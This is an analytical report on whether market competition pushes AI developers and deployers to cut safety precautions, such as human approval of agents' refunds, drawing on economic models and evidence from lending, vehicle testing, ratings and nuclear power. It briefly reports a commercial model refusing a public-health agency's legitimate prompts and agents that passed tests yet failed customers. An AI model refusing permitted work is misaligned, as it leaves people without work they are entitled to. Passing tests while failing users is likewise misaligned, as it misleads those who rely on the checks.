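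Choi and colleagues find that the effect of competition depends on how likely a system is to be unsafe. Suppose liability equals profit and the first mover keeps 70% of the market. Under their formulas, if the chance that a system is unsafe is below 50%, both firms would release immediately even if they were acting together. Between 50% and 58%, competition causes a race to the bottom. From 58% to about 73%, there is too little early entry. Above that, neither firm releases early whether or not they compete, so competition causes no distortion.

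Each problem can occur within its boundaries, but whether it does also depends on how good the tests are and how closely the risks are correlated. The three regimes are based on the assumption that when both firms rushing and both firms waiting are stable outcomes, the firms settle on the one that is better for them. Without that assumption, races driven by fear of missing out can also appear in the middle regime, and a race is possible under a much wider range of conditions.

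"Too little entry" here means less entry than would maximize the firms' joint profit. Choi and colleagues show that if the harm to society is large enough and the two periods matter about equally, society does best when neither firm releases early. In that case, the firms' reluctance to go first may benefit everyone else.

### What liability can correct

A developer working alone can also release at the wrong time, because it receives only part of the benefit of its system and pays for only part of the harm. Choi and colleagues derive a simple condition for the two to balance:

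L = D / (1 + C)

D is the total harm to society and C is the benefit to consumers. All quantities are measured relative to the developer's profit, which is set to 1. Suppose consumers gain 3 and a catastrophe would do 40 in harm. The developer's profit is a quarter of the total benefit of 4, so it should pay for a quarter of the harm, or 10. If it had to pay all 40, it would be too cautious, because it would bear all of the harm while receiving only a quarter of the benefit.

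When there are two developers, this condition also makes their joint interest match society's. They still race, because each gains by getting ahead of the other. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest weakening first-mover advantages and making AI systems less alike, for example through public support for open models and wider access to computing power. If that is not enough, they see a case for direct regulation of premature deployment.

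A large enough liability could still stop a particular race. In the 52% case above, raising the liability from 1 to 1.5 increases the expected loss from 0.04 to 0.30, and both developers would wait. The model leaves out whether courts would impose such a sum on a deployer and whether the deployer could pay it.

### From developers to deployers

The developers in the model are identical, with the same risk appetite, beliefs and exposure. None is bolder than the others, yet they can still push one another into releasing early. This weakens the claim about bold deployers, because a fall in precautions across an industry would not prove that a bold firm had started it.

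Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that they leave out firms' investment in safety. Firms in their model choose when to release a system, not how much human approval or access control to put around it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) includes such investment in a model with one developer and several competing deployers.

The first-mover advantage is probably smaller for most deployers than for developers. Choi and colleagues attribute it to user data that improves a developer's model, AI that speeds up work on the next model, and the cost of switching supplier. A travel agency does not build the next model, and its rival can rent the same AI agent a week later. The agency may face switching costs if it changes developer, but its own customers can compare fares elsewhere in a minute. A bank might have a larger advantage, because people seldom move their accounts.

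Deployers have a different reason to go fast: dropping the approval step saves money every month. A rival has higher costs until it matches the saving by dropping its own step. This is closer to the example of the two agencies than to a race for lasting market share.

The correlation between firms' failures, by contrast, may be as strong for deployers as for developers. Two agencies that rent the same model share its weaknesses, so a flaw that leads one agency's AI agent to misread a refund policy could easily affect the other's. But the flaw would do far less damage at an agency whose agent can only look up bookings.

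The model's assumption that testing is imperfect also seems to hold for deployers, since VentureBeat's survey found agents that passed their tests and then failed customers. The assumption that failures become public is less realistic. In the model, everyone learns after one period whether a released system was safe, but an agency whose agent has paid out thousands of mistaken refunds may tell nobody. Its rivals then have less to gain by waiting to learn from it. Deployers are therefore probably less likely to wait too long than the model implies, but secrecy may also let a bad practice spread before anyone knows that it is bad.

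The model also assumes that a developer can withdraw an unsafe system and prevent further harm. An agency can switch off its agent and try to recover a mistaken refund, but it cannot recover leaked passport details. A firm gains less from using an early release as an experiment when the damage is harder to undo.

### When a neighbour's carelessness makes care less useful

Firms can also weaken one another's precautions without competing for customers. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) describe two airlines deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs. Each would screen only the bags its own passengers check in, so a bomb could still reach its planes in a bag transferred from the other airline.

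Suppose a bomb on a plane would cost an airline 1,000. If the airline does not screen its own bags, it has a 10% chance of losing a plane to a bomb in one of them. If another airline does not screen, there is a separate 20% chance of losing the plane to a bomb in a transferred bag. Screening costs 95.

If the neighbour screens its bags, screening prevents an expected loss of 100, which is more than its cost of 95. If the neighbour doesn't, screening is worth only 80, because a fifth of the time a transferred bomb would have destroyed the plane anyway. The airline therefore does best by copying its neighbour. Both outcomes are stable, even though each airline pays 95 when both screen and has an expected loss of 280 when neither does.

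In general, with p as the chance of a bomb from an airline's own bags, q as the chance of one from an unscreened neighbour, L as the loss and c as the cost of screening, both outcomes are stable when:

pL(1 − q) < c < pL

The airlines may also have different screening costs. If screening costs one airline 105, it never screens. A neighbour with a cost of 95 then stops screening too, but one with a cost of 75 continues. Kunreuther and Heal show that an outcome in which one airline screens and the other does not can be stable only if their costs differ by at least pqL, which is 20 in this example. As with the travel agencies, the less careful firm can pull down a neighbour that resembles it but not one that gains much more from being careful.

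Kunreuther and Heal cite a real example of this danger, Pan Am flight 103, which a bomb destroyed over Lockerbie in 1988. The bag containing the bomb went from Malta through Frankfurt to London, where it was loaded onto the Pan Am plane. Nobody inspected it in Frankfurt or London.

### Harm to one firm and harm to all

The airline result depends on the assumption that a second bomb would do no further damage once the first had destroyed the plane. If losses added up instead, screening would save an airline an expected 100 whatever its neighbour did, so the neighbour's carelessness would give it no reason to stop screening.

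For most mistakes by travel agencies' AI agents, the total harm is probably the sum of the harm each firm causes. If Fir's agent gives the wrong refunds, Ash's approval step prevents just as many mistakes at Ash as before, though Fir may still put Ash under pressure by charging less.

But if Fir and Ash shared a booking system, and an intruder could use Fir's agent to delete everyone's bookings, Ash might lose its bookings however well it controlled its own agent. Kunreuther and Heal describe a similar risk in computer networks, where one unprotected machine can let an attacker into all the others. With ten airlines and the same probabilities as before, screening is still worth about 82 to one airline when none of the others screen, because a dangerous bag can reach only one other plane. With ten computers, any of which could infect all the rest, protecting one is worth only about 13, and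 that value approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows.

This effect does not require competition. A medicine wholesaler and a timber wholesaler do not share customers, but they might both connect their AI agents to the same supplier's ordering system. If one neglected its security, the other could have less reason to pay for its own. That would lower standards, but not in the way the claim about bold deployers describes.

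The same dependence can also help raise standards. If each airline is willing to screen once enough others do, persuading a few can lead all of them to screen. Heal and Kunreuther extended the model to firms that differ and worked out when such a cascade would occur. In a later paper, *Modeling interdependent risks* (2007), they identified the smallest group whose change would lead the others to follow, and showed that this group is also the cheapest to persuade. For AI agents that share a booking system, this might mean starting with the few agencies whose agents have the widest access.

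How much the threat of a disaster that would ruin everyone makes a firm more careful depends on what the firm can prevent by holding back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers developers and states racing to build artificial general intelligence, an AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. If a rival's disaster would ruin a firm just as surely as its own, the threat gives the firm little reason to let the rival go first. Private liability deters better because it falls on the firm that caused the damage. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that above a certain market size, developers race even when they expect success to have negative value for them.

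Shared danger can still restrain firms whose own speed adds noticeably to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that share the risk of a disaster that would end both their profits. When the firms are level, both pause if their technology is not too far ahead of what is safe, and race if it is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in such a contest low risk sustains perpetual racing, while high risk rules it out. Both papers model frontier development. A travel agency that removes an approval step does not put its whole industry at risk, so the results apply to deployers mainly where many firms depend on one system that any of them could bring down.

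### Who survives

The agency with an accident cost of 25 stayed careful and earned 30 against its bold rival. If it needs 35 to stay in business, it will eventually close. Typical precautions in the market will then fall, even though no firm changed its precautions.

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that markets select firms by their results, regardless of the reasoning behind them. The more uncertain the world, the more likely profits are to go to the "venturesome and lucky" rather than to careful people who gather facts. Other firms then copy whatever the successful ones have in common. A practice can spread this way even if it was a poor bet, because the firms that lost the same bet are no longer there to be counted.

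Accidents can also put bold firms out of business, so bold firms become overrepresented only if lost business closes a larger share of careful firms than accidents close of bold ones. Suppose a trade starts with 100 bold agencies and 100 careful ones. If accidents close 10% of the bold agencies each year and lost business closes 20% of the careful ones, about 59 bold and 33 careful agencies will remain after five years. If lost business closes only 5% of the careful agencies each year, about 77 of them will remain and the bold agencies will be in the minority.

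*On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1999) tests a related idea, that contests with a single winner favour those who take risks. Its model is about how human preferences evolve, so the winner passes its strategy on to the next generation. One example compares a certain score of 1 with a gamble that scores 2.5 a third of the time and 0.25 otherwise, which also averages 1. In a contest between two players, the safe choice beats the gamble two times out of three, so gambling dies out. In a contest of ten, with five players of each type, a safe player can win only if all five gamblers fail, which happens about 13% of the time.

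The general result is that large groups favour the kind of risk-taking that gives the best chance of the very highest scores, while small groups need not favour risk-taking at all. The result for large groups weakens when the whole population competes in one contest instead of many separate ones. Most travel agencies are not in a contest with one winner anyway, since several can make a living in the same city.

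However, removing human approval is a different kind of gamble from the one in their example, because it usually earns a little more and occasionally loses a lot. For example, an agency without an approval step might earn 55 in nine years out of ten and lose 100 in the tenth. Its average is 39.5, well below the 50 that a careful agency earns every year, yet it has a 90% chance of coming out ahead in any given year. An agency taking this kind of gamble would win most contests even against a single rival. Anyone who judged the agencies by last year's profits would usually conclude that the approval step was a waste of money.

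That impression can last longer when accidents are rarer. If removing the approval step causes a ruinous failure in 1% of agencies each year, about 95 out of 100 bold agencies will have avoided one after five years. All 100 will have made the same decision, but in Alchian's account, people call those who depart from the rules and succeed innovators, and those who fail "reckless violators of tried-and-true rules".

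## Does safety depend on the deployers or on the developer that supplies them?

A travel agency can catch some of its AI agent's mistakes by requiring a person to approve refunds, but how many mistakes the agent makes depends largely on the developer's training. If that training were good enough, even the most risk-tolerant agency might do little harm by dropping its approval step. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by Nikita Tsoy, models who pays for this kind of safety when one developer supplies several competing deployers. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots may give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

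### One developer and several deployers

The developer first decides how much safety training to give its model. Each deployer then bargains separately with the developer over an access fee. Next, each deployer can pay for more safety training using its own data, which helps nobody else. Finally, the deployers compete for customers. Each decides how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy it all. At every step, each firm does whatever earns it the most, given what has already happened.

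AI makes each sale cheaper to produce but adds an accident cost, such as a fine or a loss of reputation. More safety training reduces that cost, quickly at first and then more slowly. The level of safety that a deployer wants is:

k = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1 + β))

- k is the amount of safety training, counted in examples that suit the deployer's own task.
- b is the accident cost on each sale when the model has only its baseline safety.
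- β, the learning exponent, is how fast accidents fall as training increases. If β is 1, doubling the examples halves the accident cost.
- A is how much profit the deployer loses when the cost of each sale rises by one unit.
- λ is the price of one more example.

A deployer reaches this level by adding examples until the next one would cost as much as it saves. Suppose β is 1 and an agency would lose $1 million to accidents at the baseline (b times A). If examples cost $25 each, the agency does best with 200. They cost $5,000 and leave $5,000 in accident losses, for a total of $10,000. With 100 or 400 examples, the total would be $12,500.

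The agency does not have to buy all 200 examples, because the developer has already done some training. General training suits the agency's task less well, so 10,000 of the developer's examples might be worth only 100 of the agency's own. The agency would then add 100. If the developer's training were worth only 50, the agency would add 150, and the final level would still be 200. The developer determines the level only if its training is worth more than 200 of the agency's examples, because the agency then adds nothing.

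### Why deployers compete to be safer

In this model, competition gives deployers a reason to be more careful. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. The agency counts all of the extra profit as a gain, although the part taken from rivals adds nothing to the industry's total profit.

The share of a deployer's gain from being safer that comes from its rivals depends on the number of deployers and on their substitutability. Substitutability is 0 if customers see the deployers' services as unrelated and 1 if they see them as identical. With two deployers and a substitutability of 0.5, 25 cents of every extra dollar that a deployer earns by being safer comes from its rival. With five deployers, 57 cents does. The deployers therefore buy more safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, which includes the developer's.

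The table shows what Tsoy's formulas give for this case if the learning exponent is 1 and the deployers spend enough for their own choice to decide the level.

| Safety level (two deployers' choice = 100) | Two deployers | Five deployers |
|---|---|---|
| What the deployers choose | 100 | 83 |
| Best for the industry's joint profit | 87 | 54 |
| Best for firms and customers together, if firms pay for all the harm | 115 | 86 |
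| Best for firms and customers together, if customers suffer as much preventable harm again without compensation | 150 | 115 |

Two deployers choose a safety level about 1.15 times the industry's optimum, and five choose one about 1.53 times the optimum. The absolute level is about 17% lower with five deployers, because each has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of training. The ratio still rises because the industry's optimum falls even faster.

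The fall matters to customers because the accident cost on each sale is about 21% higher with five deployers than with two. Total sales are also about 56% higher, so the total cost of accidents nearly doubles.

Deployers can invest more than the industry would like and still invest too little for firms and customers together. Customers benefit when lower accident costs lead to lower prices, so the best level for both groups combined is higher than what either two or five deployers choose. At this degree of substitutability, deployers would exceed that level only if there were more than seven of them. The shortfall is larger if customers also suffer uncompensated harm.

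Competition can also increase because the deployers' services become more alike, which affects safety differently. With two deployers, safety falls as substitutability rises to about 0.67, then increases as substitutability rises further. So even within one model, more competition can raise or lower safety.

### Why the developer may do too little

The developer's training helps every deployer at once, so it is often the cheaper way to make AI safer. But the developer receives only part of the benefit, through its fees. Suppose it has half the bargaining power and charges by subscription, the deployers add some training of their own, and the value of the developer's training examples to a deployer grows with the square root of the number of examples. The developer then provides only a quarter of the training that would maximise joint profit.

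The deployers would all gain if they paid the developer to do more safety training. They don't, because each negotiates its own fee, and only after the developer has finished training. As long as the deployers add safety training themselves, they make up the shortfall, so the developer's low spending makes safety more expensive but doesn't reduce it.

With enough deployers, the developer's training provides more safety than any of them would have bought, so they add none and the developer decides the level of safety. That level may still be too low for the industry, but not always, because deployers that compete hard for customers will also pay more for a safer model. If the developer had half the bargaining power and charged subscription fees, it would provide too little safety with two deployers and slightly too much with five.

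### What the model leaves out

Tsoy considers only small accidents, such as toxic replies or bad advice, that become more frequent as firms use AI more. The results do not apply to a single failure that ruins a company or harms a whole country. In the paper, deployers also pay the accident costs, and the developer pays none directly. According to an appendix, shifting some of those costs to the developer would change only the fees. How the two split the costs matters less than how much of the harm falls on others.

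Safety in this model also differs from an approval step. Training is a fixed cost that makes every later sale cheaper, so it helps a firm win customers, whereas a person who checks refunds adds to the cost of every refund. If the checks save the agency more than they cost, competition encourages it to keep them, just as it encourages training, but if most of the savings go to other people, competition encourages the agency to drop them. Tsoy's result is therefore compatible with the race between the two travel agencies described earlier.

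### What a bold deployer would change

The deployers in the main model are identical and care only about their average profit, so none has an unusual risk appetite. An appendix allows their accident costs to differ, which gives some idea of what a bold deployer would do. With a learning exponent of 1, a firm that gave accident losses half as much weight as its rivals would want about 71% as much safety training. Cedar, the agency that would bear only 30% of the damage from a failure, would want about 55% as much training as Ash, which would bear all of it.

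Their rivals would not copy them, because in Tsoy's model a deployer's choice of safety training does not depend on its rivals' choices. Bold and cautious firms can therefore exist side by side, each with its own level of training. This result depends partly on Tsoy's simplifying assumption that accident costs and the savings from AI are small compared with profit margins. Without that assumption, a careless firm that paid for its own accidents would lose some business to careful firms, which would then have slightly more reason to invest in safety training.

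A bold firm could still affect its rivals by saving money elsewhere, such as by dropping human approval. In the case with two deployers, suppose its saving on each sale is a fifth of the gap between the cost of a sale and the most any customer would pay. The careful deployer then sells about 7% less and buys about 3% less safety training, which is a small effect and far from a race to the bottom.

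In Tsoy's model, unlike the earlier example of two agencies, one firm's carelessness does not make carelessness more profitable for the others, so there is no strategic complementarity. Deciding which is more realistic requires evidence that the surveys of what firms let their agents do cannot provide.

A bold deployer might also lead the developer to do less safety training. When that training sets the level of safety for everyone, the amount the developer does depends on what all the deployers together stand to lose from accidents. If one of five deployers gave accidents half the usual weight, that total would fall by a tenth. With subscription fees and the same square-root rule as before, the level of safety would fall by only about 3%. The bold deployer would also receive the same training as everyone else, so the developer would set a minimum level of safety for it.

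### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

A regulator could also set a minimum safety level. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that a low minimum for deployers alone can leave the final product less safe than no minimum. A regulator might reasonably choose to apply the minimum to deployers because they know how they use the model.

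The simplest model has one developer and one deployer, who agree how to divide the revenue before either starts work. The developer makes the product safe to some level, and the deployer can then make it safer. Revenue rises in proportion to the final level of safety. Each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so each additional unit of safety costs more than the last.

Suppose that revenue equals the final safety level, each firm's cost equals the square of the safety it adds, and the firms split the revenue equally. With no rule, each firm adds 0.25, so the final level is 0.50 and each earns a profit of about 0.19.

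Suppose a regulator now requires the deployer to reach a safety level of at least 0.49, which is below the product's current level. The developer can then add nothing and leave the deployer to do all the safety work. The deployer will do it because it still makes a tiny profit and would otherwise have to leave the market. The developer saves its costs, and the final safety level falls to 0.49.

| Minimum level | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
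|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.38 for the deployer | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 0.49 for the deployer | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 for the deployer | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer and 1.00 for the deployer | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The damage can be much greater than 0.01. By the same formulas, a minimum of 0.38 is just high enough to make it worthwhile for the developer to stop contributing, and safety then falls by almost a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, and one above 0.50 makes the product safer, though the deployer gets almost none of the benefit. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum will backfire whenever each firm gets a share of the revenue.

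Minimum safety levels for both firms can make both better off. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and each firm earns more than it did with no rule. The firms could not have achieved this with a promise alone, because without the rule the promise would not have been believable. Once the developer had added 0.50, the deployer would have preferred to add only 0.25.

In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard does not backfire in this way. A minimum below what deployers would choose anyway changes nothing, and a higher one never lowers the final level of safety, though a very strict one might lead firms not to use AI. The models seem to differ because of how deployers respond when the developer does less. In Tsoy's model, deployers make up the difference with or without a rule, provided they are adding training of their own. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a deployer without a rule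 adds the same 0.25 whatever the developer has done, so it fills the gap only when a rule makes it do so.

The timing of the bargain also matters. Tsoy's developer negotiates its fees after training, so if it does less training, deployers have higher accident costs and will pay it less. The developer in the other model secures its share before training.

Whether a weak rule would backfire in practice may therefore depend on whether deployers notice that a model has become worse. An agency that measures its agent's mistakes could add its own checks or demand a lower price, but Elm, the agency that has never thought about the risk, would do neither.

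### Protections for everyone and protections for one customer

In both models, the developer's safety work is built into the product that deployers receive. Real developers also supply protections that they can change for each customer. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how this works for Claude, the AI model developed by Anthropic.

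The commercial version of Claude has three kinds of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably. It also runs safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, and it requires customers to accept a usage policy that prohibits certain applications.

Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security customers, differs from its commercial models in monitoring and usage policy. The monitoring gives each prompt a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy for the US Defense Department had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing that policy and could not directly see how the department used the models.

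Even protections inside the model can vary if a customer is important enough to get its own version. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. The protection was sensible for most customers, but the agency had a good reason to ask about disease. Anthropic then worked with the agency and its suppliers to make the model usable for public health work.

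This distinction limits how far a bold deployer can lower other firms' safety through their shared developer. If a travel agency persuades the developer to relax a setting or contract term for that agency alone, its rivals' settings and terms do not change. The agency directly lowers its rivals' protection only if the developer changes the model or the default settings for everyone. Tsoy's result that the developer's training protects even the boldest deployer applies only to protections that the deployer cannot switch off.

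### The Defense Department and Anthropic

In 2026 the developer Anthropic refused a demand for looser terms from a very large customer, the US Defense Department. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn, according to the district court's order, the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

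Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, the department's spokesman said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the argument was mostly about who should decide.

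On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. He gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth designated the company a risk to the military supply chain.

Within hours, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, the rival developer OpenAI said it had agreed to supply its own models for use on classified systems. OpenAI says that it has many of the same concerns as Anthropic, but critics think its agreement still permits a wide range of military uses, including surveillance of US citizens. The department found another supplier quickly, but whether it got much looser terms is disputed.

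Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal designations, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. On 27 August the district court found that one designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It also said the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant the request.

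The department is a poor model for an ordinary deployer because it has powers over developers that a business such as a travel agency lacks. Hegseth threatened to cut Anthropic off from anyone affiliated with the department, or to use emergency powers to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

But the dispute does apply to private firms in one respect, because a travel agency can also change suppliers. One developer's refusal does not create a minimum standard if another developer will sell what the customer wants. Tsoy suggests that adding more developers to the model would lower fees without changing the level of safety. That is plausible for accidents that every deployer wants to avoid, but less so for restrictions that a customer sees as an obstacle.

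The disputed restrictions were terms in one customer's contract, so removing them would not have changed the version of Claude that a travel agency uses. But the government's reaction could affect private firms. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise defense contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor might therefore change developers to keep its largest customer, regardless of its own risk appetite and even if it preferred Anthropic's restrictions.

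At around the same time, Anthropic did loosen a commitment that affected everyone, by narrowing the conditions under which it would delay a model that could cause a catastrophe. Axios presents this as a result of competition among developers, and the new policy mentions whether Anthropic has a significant lead. This is better evidence of a race between developers than of pressure from risk-tolerant customers. Some customers may have rewarded caution, since Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company refused the department's demand.

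### Buyers that demand more

The same department had also demanded very strict security, vetting Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret facility clearance. In June 2025 the department and the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, approved Claude at the highest levels of cloud security certification for unclassified work. Anthropic's usage restrictions were in place throughout, and the district court found that the department had not treated them as a security risk.

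So one customer wanted more protection against data leaks and less against surveillance. Leaked military data would harm the department itself, while a surveillance system that collected too much would mainly harm the people it watched. The executives in EY's December survey likewise put securing their own data ahead of speed. Large buyers can therefore push a developer towards greater safety, but they probably push hardest where they would suffer the damage themselves.

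Other customers can benefit when a developer meets a strict buyer's demands. Two months after the security approval, Anthropic and the General Services Administration announced an agreement to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of the federal government. An office that could not have spent 18 months vetting a supplier might get a product that had already passed that vetting.

There is less evidence that private buyers have this effect. The drug company MSD puts limits on its suppliers' AI agents, which protects MSD but does not show that any supplier changed what it sells to others. Stronger evidence would be a security feature that a developer built for one large company and then turned on for all its customers.

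A small travel agency is unlikely to get its own version of Claude, whether safer or less restricted. It has to accept the developer's training and most of its safeguards, or find another developer.

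## What happened when bold and cautious firms competed in other industries?

In the example of two travel agencies, the careful one copied its bold rival only if losing business would cost it more than extra accidents. A model cannot show how often real firms are in that position, but researchers have studied several older industries in which competition increased. They measured precautions or accidents, whereas most surveys of AI measure adoption. Mortgage lenders and vehicle testers became laxer, while nuclear plants and airlines did not clearly become less safe.

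### Lenders that faced new rivals

Mortgage lending is the closest parallel because a lender, like an agency with an approval step, decides how carefully to check each case before approving it. Checking costs money and turns customers away, and the damage from not checking appears only later, when borrowers cannot repay. In the United States, subprime loans, which go to people with weak or short credit histories, grew from 9% of new mortgage lending in 2000 to 20% in 2006. Large financial institutions that had never made such loans moved into the market.

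In *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (2009), Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven examined how established lenders responded when new lenders entered their area. They used records of more than 50 million mortgage applications and measured a lender's standards mainly by its denial rate, the share of applications it turned down. For 379 metropolitan areas, they compared the denial rate of established lenders with the share of applications that went to lenders new to the area that year. They controlled for lasting differences between areas, nationwide changes, and local conditions such as house prices, incomes and unemployment.

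Established subprime lenders rejected about 1.5 fewer of every 100 applications where the newcomers' share was 10 percentage points higher. This effect was modest, since they rejected 51 of every 100 on average. Among prime lenders, whose borrowers have better credit records, the effect was less than a sixth as large and barely distinguishable from chance. There was no clear effect across all lenders together.

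Dell'Ariccia and colleagues conclude that competition from newcomers "forced" local lenders to lower their standards. But the newcomers may not have been especially bold. New subprime lenders turned down 47% of applications on average, only four percentage points less than established ones. Newcomers in general also paid slightly less to borrow the money they lent, about 2.7% compared with 2.9% for established lenders. A cautious lender with cheaper funds could also have put pressure on its rivals.

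The denial rate is also an imperfect measure of care. It falls if better borrowers apply, and the data did not include credit scores. Because the average was weighted by the number of applications each lender received, it would also fall if the laxer established lenders attracted more applicants, even if no lender changed its standards. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues warn against treating their estimates as proof of cause and effect. But they found almost no correlation between established lenders' past denial rates and later entry by new lenders, so strict local lenders probably did not attract the newcomers.

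Standards could have fallen even without a bold lender. In one theory the paper draws on, each bank knows its own customers, so checking strangers is worthwhile because another bank may already have refused them. In a boom, many applicants are new to every bank, so strangers are less likely to be other banks' rejects, and banks find it profitable to stop checking. *Credit booms and lending standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2012), the journal version of the study, emphasizes this growth in demand, and its abstract does not mention lenders new to the market.

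Lenders also had less to lose from a bad loan if they could sell it, just as Cedar, the travel agency, would bear only part of the damage from a failure. From 2004 on, subprime denial rates were about 2.3 percentage points lower in areas where the share of loans that lenders sold within a year was 10 percentage points higher.

### When customers want less care

A driver whose car pollutes too much would usually prefer a lax emissions test. In New York State, private garages carry out these tests for a fee that the state fixes, so they cannot compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. Passing a car also helps a garage keep the owner as a customer for future repairs, since owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the following year.

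Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. They compared pass rates at stations with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, allowing for the year, the broad area, and each car's make, model, age and mileage. Each additional rival raised the chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so with each additional rival, roughly one in 80 cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. The first rival appears to have had about three times the average effect.

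Two comparisons provide indirect evidence that mechanics cheated. The first looks at stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. These stations did not become more lenient when there were more stations nearby. The second looks at cars of different ages, because mechanics can cheat more easily on older cars by erasing their stored fault codes. Erasing the codes also resets some of the car's monitors, which need many miles of driving before they are ready again. The rules allow two unready monitors in cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one in newer cars. Each additional rival station raised the pass rate for the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

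A firm under strong pressure from customers can therefore still keep its standards if the rules make cheating difficult. A human approval step for an AI agent's refunds is more like the test on the older cars, because outsiders cannot easily check it.

Bennett and colleagues also conclude that new stations led the race to the bottom. Each nearby rival raised a new station's pass rate about four times as much as an established station's. But with no rivals nearby, a new station's pass rate was almost one percentage point lower than an established station's. By these estimates, a new station is more lenient than an established one only when it has at least five rivals nearby. Since 94% of stations had fewer, the newcomers were not the boldest firms in most places.

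The typical station hardly changed either. Among stations that never had a nearby rival, 10.9% were in the strictest tenth of the state, compared with 9.1% of those that had one. Differences among less strict stations were small enough to be chance. Competition mainly reduced the number of unusually strict stations, a much smaller effect than the claim about bold deployers requires.

Manufacturers may respond to competition similarly. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research in which carmakers facing fiercer competition cheated more on emissions.

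Credit ratings create the same conflict of interest. A company pays an agency to rate its bonds and wants a high rating, but the investors who use the rating for free want an accurate one. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries where Fitch grew quickly with industries where it grew more slowly. As Fitch's share rose, the two established agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. Standard & Poor's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, where Fitch's share was low, companies with a speculative rating were 7.7 times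 as likely to default within three years as those with a safer, investment-grade rating. Where Fitch's share was high, they were 2.2 times as likely.

Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition weakened the agencies' reason to protect their reputations. A strict agency loses some business now in return for trust that brings it business later. If a new rival will take part of that later business, strictness is worth less. Defaults are rare and may come years after the rating, so investors are slow to discover that an agency has become careless.

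The main weakness is that Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were already changing in ways that affected ratings. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out by predicting Fitch's later market share from its 1995 share, and still found that rating quality fell. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) used the same measure of competition, controlled for unobserved differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. The evidence that competition inflated ratings is therefore disputed, and neither study shows that Fitch had a larger risk appetite than its rivals.

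### When a shutdown costs more than care

Evidence from nuclear power suggests the opposite. From the late 1990s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at the reactors that the utilities sold with the change over the same period at those they kept. This difference-in-differences method removes trends that affected every reactor. Safety improved at the reactors with new owners. They had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced more electricity, which one might expect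 to lead to more accidents.

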